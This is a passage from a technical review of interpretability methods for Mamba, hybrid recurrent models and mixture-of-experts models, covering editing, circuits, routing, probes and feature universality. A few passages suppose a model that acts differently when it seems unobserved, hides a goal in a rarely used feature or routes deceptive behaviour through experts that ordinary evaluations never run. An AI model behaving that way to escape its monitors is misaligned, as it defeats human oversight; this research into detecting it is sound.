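Since Mamba has no feed-forward matrix, Sharma and colleagues tried editing three others: the matrices that feed the convolution and the gate, and the output matrix. They tested 2,000 edits in each layer. An edit had to change the answer, still work when they reworded the question, and leave related facts unchanged. Edits to all three matrices worked over a range of early to middle layers, and edits to the output matrix worked best. In the gate and output matrices, edits became less effective after about layer 43, near where the subject's information moved to the final token in the patching experiment.

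That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sharma and colleagues cite a study of transformers by Peter Hase and colleagues, which found that the places patching identifies are not always the best places to edit. An edit can succeed by overriding a fact downstream of where the model stores it. The experiment shows that ROME works in Mamba once a researcher picks a new matrix, but it reveals much less about where Mamba stores facts.

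Mamba and Pythia also looked up facts in similar ways. For each of 26 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, Sharma and colleagues replaced the model's computation with one linear formula fitted on five examples. The formula matched the model's answer more than half the time for 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

### A partial circuit for choosing a name

Indirect object identification is a standard test for circuit analysis. A typical prompt is "Ana, Ben and Carl went to a shop. Carl and Ana gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Ben". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of attention heads with distinct roles.

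Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for a counterpart in a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which answers about 96 percent of such prompts correctly. They changed one name in each prompt so that the answer was different, then copied activations from the changed prompt's run into the original run. Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effect on the answer. Deleting the output of either layer also hurt performance the most, although they could delete about half of all the layers one after another with little loss of accuracy. GPT-2 Small tolerated similar deletions.

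To find the layers that move names between tokens, they had to devise a new intervention. They gave every layer's convolution inputs from the changed prompt, so that neither the convolution nor the recurrent state had the original names to pass on. They then restored one layer at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers. Layer 0 was missing from 82 percent of the sets, so it seems to process tokens mostly separately. The method can't detect information that both prompts share, because the changed prompt supplies it too.

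Inside layer 39, the convolution moves each name one position forward, so the name enters the recurrent state at the token after it. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this by patching the parts of the convolution separately. They don't know why it happens.

They also rewrote names by first averaging, for each name, the vectors that enter layer 39's recurrent part one token after the name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model favour the new name more than 95 percent of the time. The averages were interchangeable among the first three names in a prompt, but worked much less well for the two names in the second sentence. The model evidently represents a repeated name differently. Since the convolution in layer 39 doesn't reach far enough back to detect the repetition, an earlier layer must detect it.

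This leaves the most interesting step unexplained, which is how the model works out which name was not repeated. It is unknown how the layers before 39 do this, or how the later layers turn the result into a word. The components are also coarse. A Mamba layer contains many channels, so calling layer 39 a bottleneck explains less than saying what a particular attention head does.

Automated circuit search carried over with few changes. It treats every connection between two layers as an edge, and patches an edge by subtracting one layer's output from a later layer's input and adding the output from the changed prompt. This requires only that layers add their outputs to a residual stream. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge without a separate run for each. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso extended it to score edges at each token position, and used a slower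 method to prune connections within layers. The resulting circuit chose the right name in 88 percent of new prompts. It was consistent with the manual finding that layer 39's convolution moves names forward. But researchers still have to work out what each component does, because neither method shows this.

The same convolution may change how Mamba continues repeated sequences. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that Mamba's induction circuit works much like a transformer's, though Mamba implements it slightly differently. A transformer's induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to record what came before each token. Mamba's convolution gives each position direct access to the token before it, so a single layer could in principle do the work of both heads. Someone looking for two attention-like components in separate layers might then miss the circuit.

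### Function vectors in hybrid models

The knockout, tracing and name experiments used pure Mamba or Mamba-2 models with at most 7 billion parameters, whereas the large recurrent models now in use are hybrids. None of these experiments examined refusal or deception. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

Circuit analysis would be much easier in a hybrid if its relatively few attention layers did most of the computation behind the behavior being studied. Research on function vectors gives some support for the idea that they do. When a prompt lists several countries with their capitals, certain attention heads in a transformer produce a function vector, which represents the task of naming a capital. Adding that vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model do the task.

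Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function vectors in transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, all with about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled examples, and measured how much it raised the score of the correct answer. In recurrent layers, they treated each state-space head as an attention head, except in the original Mamba, where they treated the whole layer as a single head.

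After ranking the heads, they steered the top 2 to 20 percent on prompts without examples, and in a separate test replaced the same heads' outputs with averages. On 17 tasks that draw on stored knowledge, steering helped transformers, Mamba and both hybrids, but hardly affected Mamba-2. In the hybrids, most of the top heads were in attention layers. This is most striking in Zamba2, where only 7.5 percent of the heads are attention heads (six attention layers with 32 heads each, compared with 37 Mamba-2 layers with 64 heads each). Steering Zamba2's attention heads improved its answers far more than steering its Mamba-2 heads did.

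The results for pure Mamba-2 suggest that the recurrent heads do matter for these tasks. Mamba-2 has no attention layers and still learns from examples. Steering barely affected it, but ablating its top heads did about as much damage as in other models. Wang and colleagues suggest that its heads may be too small to hold a task individually. If several heads share the task, steering will understate their importance in Zamba2 as well.

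The other hybrid, Hymba, runs attention and Mamba heads side by side in every layer. Steering both kinds of head helped more than steering only the attention heads, so the Mamba heads contribute something. Replacing the outputs of low-ranked heads did more damage than replacing those of the top Mamba heads, which suggests that the ranking missed important components.

Looking only at attention is even harder to justify for tasks that require understanding a passage, such as classifying its sentiment. On 16 such tasks, function vectors explained much less of the performance in every architecture, and the top heads were mostly different. Steering the Mamba heads of either hybrid consistently lowered its scores. Those heads may do something that the function-vector method can't detect.

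### What an analysis of attention alone would miss

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that in hybrid models, softmax attention looks up information, while the recurrent linear-attention layers help build the query that determines what it looks up. The finding held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. In larger models, several blocks build the query together, which probably makes the process harder to trace.

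So an attention pattern in a hybrid model can show which earlier text the model used without showing why. Suppose a model looks up a hidden instruction only after it detects several signs that nobody is monitoring it. The attention weights would show the lookup, but the detection might happen entirely in recurrent layers. Plain transformers have a milder version of this problem. Their queries also depend on earlier layers, but the earlier layers that move information between tokens are attention layers, which researchers can examine with the same tools.

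Recurrent layers that use the delta rule have implicit attention matrices as well, though these are harder to interpret. Kimi Delta Attention's update at token r is equivalent to multiplying the state by

Mᵣ = (I − βᵣ kᵣkᵣᵀ) Diag(αᵣ)

and then adding βᵣkᵣvᵣᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Writing out the recurrence as before gives the weight of token s in the output at token t:

weight = βₛ qₜᵀ Mₜ Mₜ₋₁ ⋯ Mₛ₊₁ kₛ

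Every head has one such matrix, which makes 6,624 in Kimi K3, many fewer than in a small model of the original Mamba.

A delta-rule token erases as well as writes, which complicates knockouts. In the program that sets x to 5 and later to 7, suppose the keys are identical, there is no fading and β = 1. When the model looks up x, the weights are 0 for the first assignment and 1 for the second, and the head returns 7. If a researcher knocks out the second weight, the head returns nothing, but without the second assignment it would have returned 5. The knockout removes what the token wrote but leaves its erasure in place, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the token, which is usually what a researcher wants to know. Setting β to zero at the second assignment would remove both the write and the erasure, but it would also change what every later token reads.

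*DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a method that accounts for erasure. The method compares a run of the model with a reference run and traces the difference in the output backwards through each update of a Gated DeltaNet's state. At each step, it assigns part of the difference to the value, the key, the fading rate and β. It then follows these parts back to the input and gives each token a positive or negative score, so a token can get credit for removing information as well as for supplying it. These scores show which words influenced an answer. Finding the circuit would still require interventions on the layers in between, which researchers have to choose more carefully for delta-rule layers than for attention.

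## What do mixture-of-experts layers change?

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers complicate circuit analysis by replacing the single feed-forward network, much as recurrent layers do by replacing attention. A router picks a few experts for each token, so the model runs different weights for different tokens. This complicates any method that studies particular parts of the model.

### How a router chooses

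An MoE layer computes

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight on that output. The router multiplies x by a matrix to get one score for each expert. It keeps the k highest scores and, in many models, applies a softmax to them to get the weights. Every other expert has a weight of zero, so the chip doesn't run it.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0.99 and −1, and k is 2. The router picks experts 1 and 2 and gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. If their outputs are (1, 0) and (0, 2), the layer's output is

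y = 0.731 × (1, 0) + 0.269 × (0, 2) = (0.731, 0.538)

Suppose a researcher patches an earlier layer and this raises expert 3's score from 0.99 to 1.01. The router now picks experts 1 and 3 instead. If expert 3's output is (0, −2), the layer's output becomes (0.729, −0.542). A change of 0.02 in one score has reversed the sign of the second number. A dense feed-forward layer has no such jumps because it uses all of its weights for every token.

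A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer still adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can apply probes, lenses and steering vectors there as before. Lie detectors have worked on Kimi K3, for example, which has 896 experts in each MoE layer.

A steering vector can also change which experts run, but each router responds to only part of the residual stream. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, separate each token's vector into a component that can affect the router's scores and a component at right angles to it that cannot. A router with 128 experts responds to at most 128 directions, while the residual stream has thousands. But a steering vector at right angles to all 128 can still change which experts run one layer later. In six MoE models, the component that could not affect one router's scores predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75 percent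 of the time, compared with about 35 percent for the component that could.

The number of possible routes is enormous. The table uses the layer and expert counts that *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) lists for four open-weight models. Its last column counts routes using only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, so it understates the total.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Average expert's share of tokens | Possible sequences of top experts |
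|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 in 16 | about 10⁶³ |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 1 in 16 | about 10¹⁰¹ |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8, plus 1 that always runs | 1 in 32 | about 10⁹⁶ |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36 | 128 | 4 | 1 in 32 | about 10⁷⁶ |

*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens use only a small fraction of these routes, though a small fraction of 10¹⁰¹ could still be far too many to examine. Developers usually train routers to spread tokens fairly evenly over the experts across the training data as a whole, but an expert can still process very few tokens in the few thousand texts that a researcher collects to train a probe or find a circuit.

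### Are neurons inside experts easier to understand?

Single neurons may be less likely to mix unrelated concepts in MoE models. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found less of this mixing in toy models when the router activated a smaller share of the experts. If large models behave the same way, activating a smaller share to improve efficiency would also make them easier to interpret.

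Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested this on six dense models and six MoE models, using 58 concepts. For each concept, they chose the k neurons whose average activation differed most between tokens with and without the concept, then trained a classifier, called a k-sparse probe, on those neurons alone. A high score with k = 1 suggests that one neuron represents the concept by itself.

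With one neuron, the experts often came close to their best scores, while dense layers did much worse. The gap shrank as the number of neurons rose to 64. Mixtral, which activates 2 of 8 experts (25%), scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128 (about 6%). OLMoE, with 7 billion parameters in total, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, so total size doesn't explain the result.

However, Herbst and colleagues chose probes in a way that favours MoE models. They reported the best layer for each concept, and in MoE models also the best expert. At each value of k, a dense model had only 16 to 36 candidate probes per concept, one for each layer, while Mixtral had 256, OLMoE 1,024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B 6,144. The number of candidates rises as routing gets sparser, at least between Mixtral and Qwen3, so having more probes to choose from could produce some of the same trend.

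They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it. They started with 5,000 tokens per concept, and an average Qwen3 expert would receive about 312 of them. A quarter of those, or 78, would be left for testing, compared with 1,250 in a dense model. If no neuron carried any information and the best probe were picked on the test tokens, the best of 6,144 independent probes would reach an accuracy of about 0.71 by luck, and the best of 36 in a dense model would reach about 0.53. Such luck could inflate the experts' scores, but it can't explain nearly perfect ones.

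An uneven mix of tokens could produce a high F1 score even if the neuron adds nothing to the router's sorting. The samples had equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept before filtering, but the router may send an expert mostly one kind. If 95 percent of an expert's tokens have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The same probe would get 0.67 on an even mix.

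A fairer comparison would give both kinds of model the same number of candidates and keep the tokens that the router sent elsewhere, counting the expert's neurons as zero for those tokens. Experts might still do better, and the toy models give some reason to expect it. But the 58 concepts are mostly grammatical categories, code elements and formatting, such as whether a token is in the numerator of a LaTeX fraction, so success on them is little evidence of success at finding deception.

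### Can one label describe an expert?

Herbst and colleagues go further and argue that researchers can treat a whole expert as one interpretable unit. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian provinces and counties. To label an expert, they gave a language model 20 texts on which the expert's weighted output was especially large and asked for a one-sentence description. Another language model then used the label to distinguish ten more such texts from ten that belonged to other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8.

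These labels describe an expert at its most active, because the texts came from the top 40 of about 62,500 short sequences. A label can therefore score well and still miss most of what the expert does. Some labels failed even on the top texts. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 texts contained "i.e." and the label mentioned only abbreviations, although the expert also helped to complete words such as "jungle" and "Answers".

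One test of whether the labels predicted an expert's effect on the output used new prompts written for 30 OLMoE experts. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the expected word. OLMoE runs only eight of 64 experts per token, so this mostly shows that the router picked the right expert, but chance alone would do that only 12.5 percent of the time. The control is less convincing because the router left the expert out in 80 percent of cases on prompts written for other experts, while an expert chosen at random would be absent for 87.5 percent of tokens.

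Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that an expert usually has no single subject. They used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to predict which experts the router would pick, took the 20 most predictive features for each expert, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with the one group expected for a single subject and about 16.6 for random assignment. An expert's features are therefore more related than a random set but still quite varied. The count depends on how finely the groups divide a subject, since an expert that handles only code could occupy several groups about code.

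They suggest two reasons why an expert handles unrelated subjects. The first is that these subjects rarely occur together, so they interfere little with each other. The second is that training penalises routers that use some experts much more than others. If a batch of training text covers few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep their use even. The second reason applies only if batches are small, and OLMoE's held four million tokens, so the first seems more likely there.

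A language model predicted GPT-OSS-20B's routing with a score of 0.49 when given descriptions that combined several features, and 0.30 when given descriptions based on token statistics. Even the better score leaves much of the routing unexplained. Herbst and colleagues' higher scores don't contradict this, because an expert can have a clear role on the tokens for which its output is large and still receive many others.

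Some mixing is unsurprising because the router is a single matrix multiplication, so tokens with similar vectors get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, confirmed this in five models, but found that tokens with very different vectors can also get similar scores. Working out what an expert is for may therefore be at least as hard as working out what the vectors represent, which is already difficult in dense models.

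Specialisation is easier to see in individual neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons by how much each contributed to the layer's output, including the router's weight. They compared the top 6.25 percent for different kinds of text in six models. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples of different kinds. Neurons specific to one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also held neurons for other kinds. This could explain why some researchers find experts that specialise in a subject and others don't.

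The same work found that multiple-choice questions and free-form writing on similar content shared only about 35 percent of their top neurons, while samples in the same format shared 61 to 67 percent. A safety researcher who used multiple-choice questions to identify the neurons behind a behaviour might therefore miss many of those the model uses in ordinary answers.

### Dividing a feature among experts

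SAEs can show what an expert writes, as well as when the router picks it. If a researcher trains an SAE on the output of an MoE layer, each feature's strength before the nonlinearity is a weighted sum of that output plus a constant:

zᵢ = wᵢ · y + bᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · Eⱼ(x)) + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is the feature's row of encoder weights. Because y is a sum over experts, the formula splits exactly into one term for each active expert. In the example with four experts, let wᵢ = (1, 0.5) and bᵢ = −0.2. Expert 1 contributes 0.73 and expert 2 contributes 0.27, so after adding the bias, the feature has a strength of 0.80.

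The split works only before the nonlinearity is applied. If bᵢ were −0.9, the two contributions together would give a strength of 0.10, but either alone would leave the feature at zero, so the 0.10 couldn't be meaningfully divided between the experts.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, used this to study three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. They called an expert dominant for a feature if its average share of the positive contributions to that feature was at least 20 percent. Between 57 and 62 percent of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85 to 93 percent had one or two. The router's weights don't fully explain this concentration. In layer 30, the largest of the eight weights averaged 0.23, while the largest contribution averaged 0.51.

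Many experts had recognisable subjects. In a sample of features from one expert in layer 30, 86.7 percent concerned Java development, compared with 1.9 percent of features from the other experts. Other experts specialised in web pages, geometry, or arithmetic and polynomials. But one expert's features covered both algorithms and physical exercise, much as Lasy and colleagues would expect. An expert can write clearly separate features for two subjects even though the router's choice of that expert doesn't distinguish between them.

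The size of the dictionary may exaggerate the concentration. Many of its million features will be very narrow, such as one for the comparison sign in a binary search. The contexts that activate such a feature are so similar that the router probably sends them to the same experts every time. Zhuo and colleagues also left out negative contributions and measured shares without removing any expert. They expect that removing the dominant expert would mostly affect its own features, but this has not been tested.

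### A separate dictionary for each expert

An SAE could also use the router's choice directly. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B a dictionary of 512 features. A dictionary is available only when the router picks its expert, and it can use at most four features to rebuild that expert's output.

Assigning dictionaries by an expert's identity clearly helps explain the experts' weighted outputs. After training on ten million tokens, these dictionaries explained 51.8 percent of the variance. A version with as many features that assigned dictionaries by an expert's rank in the router's scores explained 48.1 percent, and a smaller rank-based version explained 45.8 percent. When the link between experts and dictionaries changed with every text, the figure fell to 38.7 percent.

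Part of the benefit doesn't depend on specialisation. Each expert in this model has 704 neurons, so its outputs can vary in at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions. A dictionary for one expert doesn't have to represent the other directions, even if the expert handles a random mix of subjects. Bistras and Johnson didn't measure how much of the benefit comes from this.

Bistras and Johnson also didn't compare their features with the expert's own neurons. That comparison would test Herbst and colleagues' claim that experts are clear enough to interpret without a trained dictionary. If the four strongest neurons rebuilt an expert's output as well as four learned features did, researchers could avoid much of the computation needed to train SAEs. Bistras and Johnson measured only reconstruction, so the learned features might also be no easier to understand. Their dictionaries took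 at least 10 percent longer to train than the alternative of the same size.

### Steering by switching experts on or off

Software can steer an MoE model by changing the router's scores so that chosen experts run more often or not at all. Dense models have no router, so they lack this alternative to adding a vector to the residual stream.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, used this to make models rely on a supplied document rather than on what they had learned in training. They ran questions with and without a document containing the answer, and counted how often each expert ran on the question's tokens. An expert's link to the document is the difference between the two rates:

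Δ = (share of tokens with the document) − (share of tokens without it)

While the model answered new questions, they raised the scores of experts with a large positive Δ just above all the others and lowered the scores of those with a large negative Δ below the rest, without changing the model's weights. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after steering. The last test is a control that measures ordinary reading comprehension.

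| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that contradict each other | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Document with the answer removed | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Altered facts (FaithEval) | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
| Altered facts (CF-TriviaQA) | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Altered facts (MQuake) | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Ordinary questions (MCTest) | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

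The steered models did better on most tests without getting noticeably worse at ordinary questions. But "faithful" here means following the document even when it is wrong. The steered Qwen3 answered "Google" when given a document that said Google developed the iPod. Such steering would help in a system that searches trusted records but could do harm in one that reads arbitrary web pages.

Fayyaz and colleagues identified their experts from how models process questions, but a model may use different experts when it generates a response. Wang and colleagues found that routing on a prompt didn't predict routing during the response. In deep layers, unrelated prompts could activate nearly the same experts, and experts that were inactive on the prompt still mattered during the response. Researchers identifying the experts behind a behaviour should therefore record routing during the response as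 well as on the prompt.

Forcing a whole path through the layers affects format more than subject. Ye and colleagues found that single experts mix meanings, but that tokens sharing a path through several layers have related functions. In GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the word "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents took the same path. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took different paths depending on whether it introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

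In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced colons from Python code to take the path for clock times in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9 to 79 percent, while a random path lowered it to 2 percent. Forcing the path for only the first generated token raised the share to 21 percent, and forcing it for the first four raised it to 60 percent. Once some digits have appeared, they evidently make further digits more likely.

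Topics were much harder to steer. Athmaram and colleagues built a path from Chinese words about religion and used it on neutral English prompts. English religious words became about seven times as probable as with a random path, but their total probability was only 0.8 percent. A path for money raised the probability of words about money without making them more common in the text. Paths for medicine, food, travel and several other topics had no reliable effect.

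The method not only chooses the expert but also gives it about 96 percent of the total weight, so the other seven contribute very little. Normally the top expert gets about 42 percent. With a more normal weight, the religion path still made its words about 3.5 times as probable as without steering, but the effect was not statistically significant on a second list of words. Results also varied between models, and the religion path had no effect on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

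In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that MoE models also have a direction linked to refusal. They could not reliably locate it using routing statistics, and refusal seems to be spread unevenly across the models' parts.

### Finding circuits when the path can change

Fast circuit searches, such as edge attribution patching, rely on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a very small change. In the example with four experts, expert 3 does not affect the output when its score is 0.99, so the gradient for that score is zero, even though raising the score by 0.02 changes the output drastically.

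Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*) measured how much this matters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. At the end of each multiple-choice question, they replaced one active expert in up to three layers and let later layers choose their experts as usual. They then measured how much the model's preference for the reference answer over its main competitor changed, and compared that change with gradient-based predictions. The strongest existing method they tested combined first and second derivatives at five points between the original and replacement outputs.

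A second test, on 24 questions, kept the original experts fixed in the later layers. The method's average error fell from 0.0553 to 0.00025 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 in Gemma 4. On average, the replacements still had more than 90 percent of their usual effect on the answer. Changes in later routing thus accounted for a small part of the effect but nearly all of the prediction error. Using 20 points instead of five barely helped, because derivatives taken between the jumps don't measure the jumps.

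These errors can hide important components. Xu and colleagues used each method to pick the five most influential of 32 combinations of expert replacements. In Qwen3.6, simple gradients found 54 percent of the true top five and the five-point method found 63 percent. Their own method, which also estimates how later routers will respond, found 79 percent. But it currently takes more computation than running the edited model directly, so it doesn't yet have the speed advantage of gradients.

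A simpler option is to freeze the router's choices during the search. For a given prompt, the model then behaves like a dense network made up of the chosen experts, and existing circuit methods should work much as before. But the result describes a model that cannot reroute, so a researcher who wants to know what an edit would do in use has to repeat the final test with normal routing.

Researchers can remove an expert either by setting its output to zero or by forbidding the router to pick it. In the four-expert example, setting expert 2's output to zero changes the layer's output from (0.731, 0.538) to (0.731, 0). Forbidding the router to pick expert 2 brings in expert 3 and gives (0.733, −0.534). The first method measures what expert 2 contributed, and the second measures what the model would do without it. Published ablations of experts are hard to compare unless the researchers specify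 which method they used.

Circuit studies also usually average over many prompts for the same task, and an MoE model can route those prompts through different experts. If one expert copies a name in half the prompts and another does so in the rest, removing either expert breaks only half of the answers, so each looks less important than the copying step itself. Grouping prompts by the experts they use before averaging would help, but would leave fewer prompts in each group.

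The path a model takes through its experts may not be the best one available. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that training evaluates only the experts that ran, so the router gets no feedback on how the others would have done. Retraining only the last layer's router changed how often two models solved competition mathematics problems. A model could therefore have several workable circuits for the same task, with the router's choice determining which one a researcher finds.

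The hardest case for safety is a circuit on a routing path that no test prompt follows. If a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved, the experts responsible might never run during an ordinary evaluation, and patching can't identify a part that doesn't run. A researcher can force those experts to run on the test prompts, but they would then process tokens that the router doesn't normally send them, and might behave differently than they do in normal use.

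## Do different architectures learn the same features?

Researchers have had to rebuild many of their tools for recurrent and MoE layers, but what they learned from transformers might still hold. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on the same text learn the same features. If it is true, researchers who find a feature in a transformer can expect to find it in a hybrid model trained on the same text.

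Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge toward a common form. They consider the weak version better supported, because similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models. Support for the strong version comes mostly from similarity scores, which have proved fragile.

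Suppose researchers find that transformers represent whether a user would notice a false answer. If weak universality holds, they have reason to look for the same feature in a hybrid, but they still have to fit a new probe. They might be able to reuse the old probe if strong universality holds, using a simple map between the two models' vectors.

Neither version would show that a new model is safe, because both describe features in general, while a monitor depends on particular ones. If 99 percent of a model's 300,000 features had counterparts in another model, 3,000 would not, and a rarely used feature for hiding a goal could be among them. Two models can also share a feature and use it differently. For example, both might recognise a harmful request, while only one refuses it.

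### What converges as models improve

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a strong form of universality. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even if one model processes text and another images.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the usual similarity scores exaggerate this convergence in two ways. With long vectors and few samples, even unrelated representations look similar. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Deeper models then have more chances of a high score by luck, because two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

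To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing between images and texts, repeated the comparison, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. A common measure called CKA, which compares the similarities among all the samples at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. A second measure counts how many of each sample's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85.

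Convergence may extend beyond near neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected each model's samples with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins them all. The trees of more capable models had more links in common. When shared links also had to be similar in length, the overlap fell and its rise with capability flattened out. The models' representations therefore seem to converge on which things are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

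This matters because a probe or steering vector is a single direction for the whole space. One model's space could be a bent and stretched version of another's. Each point would keep the same neighbours, but no linear map would carry directions across exactly. Language models trained on similar text should, however, have more in common than a language model and a vision model. The language models Gröger and colleagues tested were all transformers, so their results don't show the effect of switching to recurrence.

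### Matching features between Mamba and a transformer

*Towards Universality*, a paper from Fudan University, is a more direct test. It compares the features that SAEs find in Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size with the same tokenizer and training data. The researchers trained a separate SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, which gave about 295,000 features for Pythia's 12 layers and 590,000 for Mamba's 24.

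They ran both models on the same million tokens and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature with the highest correlation. These correlations averaged 0.74. Two SAEs trained on the same model don't find exactly the same features, so the researchers also measured how well the features from two Pythia SAEs matched each other.

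| What the team compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Mamba's score falls 0.26 short of perfect. SAE training accounts for 0.19 of that gap, the different random start for 0.05, and the change of architecture for only 0.02. More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. Matching features appeared at similar relative depths, so a feature in Pythia's fourth layer usually matched one near Mamba's eighth. The recurrent model RWKV scored slightly lower than Mamba.

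The 0.02 may be too small because each Pythia feature had twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the retrained Pythia, and more candidates mean more chances of a lucky match, as Gröger and colleagues explain. Correlations were even higher in the reverse search, which matched Mamba's features against Pythia's smaller set. But the Fudan team attributes this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, so the reverse search doesn't show how much the extra candidates raised the correlations in the first search.

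Simple features matched best. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning. Two features with a moderate correlation may still respond to the same theme but differ in which examples they respond to most strongly. Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so recurrence doesn't explain the trend.

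Even so, the features that matter most for safety, such as those that represent deception or being tested, would be complex, and models this small probably have few of them. The matching also shows only what activates a feature, not how it affects the output.

### What a score of 0.35 means

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, but their scores don't support their claims. They say 99.98 percent of the features in a middle layer of Mamba-130M align strongly with features in Pythia-70M, and conclude that methods developed for transformers will probably transfer to state-space models with high fidelity.

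They ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and counted a feature as firing whenever its strength was above zero. They compared features by their Jaccard score:

J = (tokens where both features fire) / (tokens where at least one fires)

Nagaraj and colleagues scored each of 12,288 Mamba features against 32,768 Pythia features and kept the highest score. These best scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. The researchers chose their categories after seeing this range and called the 12,285 features above 0.35 aligned, though a cut-off of 0.42 would have included none.

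Suppose two features each fire on n tokens and coincide on c of them. Then at least one fires on 2n − c tokens, so

J = c / (2n − c), which gives c/n = 2J / (1 + J)

At the cut-off of J = 0.35, c/n is 0.70/1.35, so when one of two equally frequent features fires, the other fires only about 52 percent of the time. Even for the best score, 0.412, the figure is only 58 percent. This is hard to reconcile with *Towards Universality*, which found nearly perfect matches in a Mamba model for almost a third of the features in a Pythia model of the same size. The two studies used different measures, SAEs and Pythia models, but one would still expect at least some close matches here.

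Two unrelated features can score 0.35 if they fire often enough. If each fires on a share p of tokens, both fire on p² of them and at least one fires on 2p − p², so their expected score is p / (2 − p).

| Share of tokens on which each feature fires | Score expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.18 |
| 52% | 0.35 |
| 58% | 0.41 |

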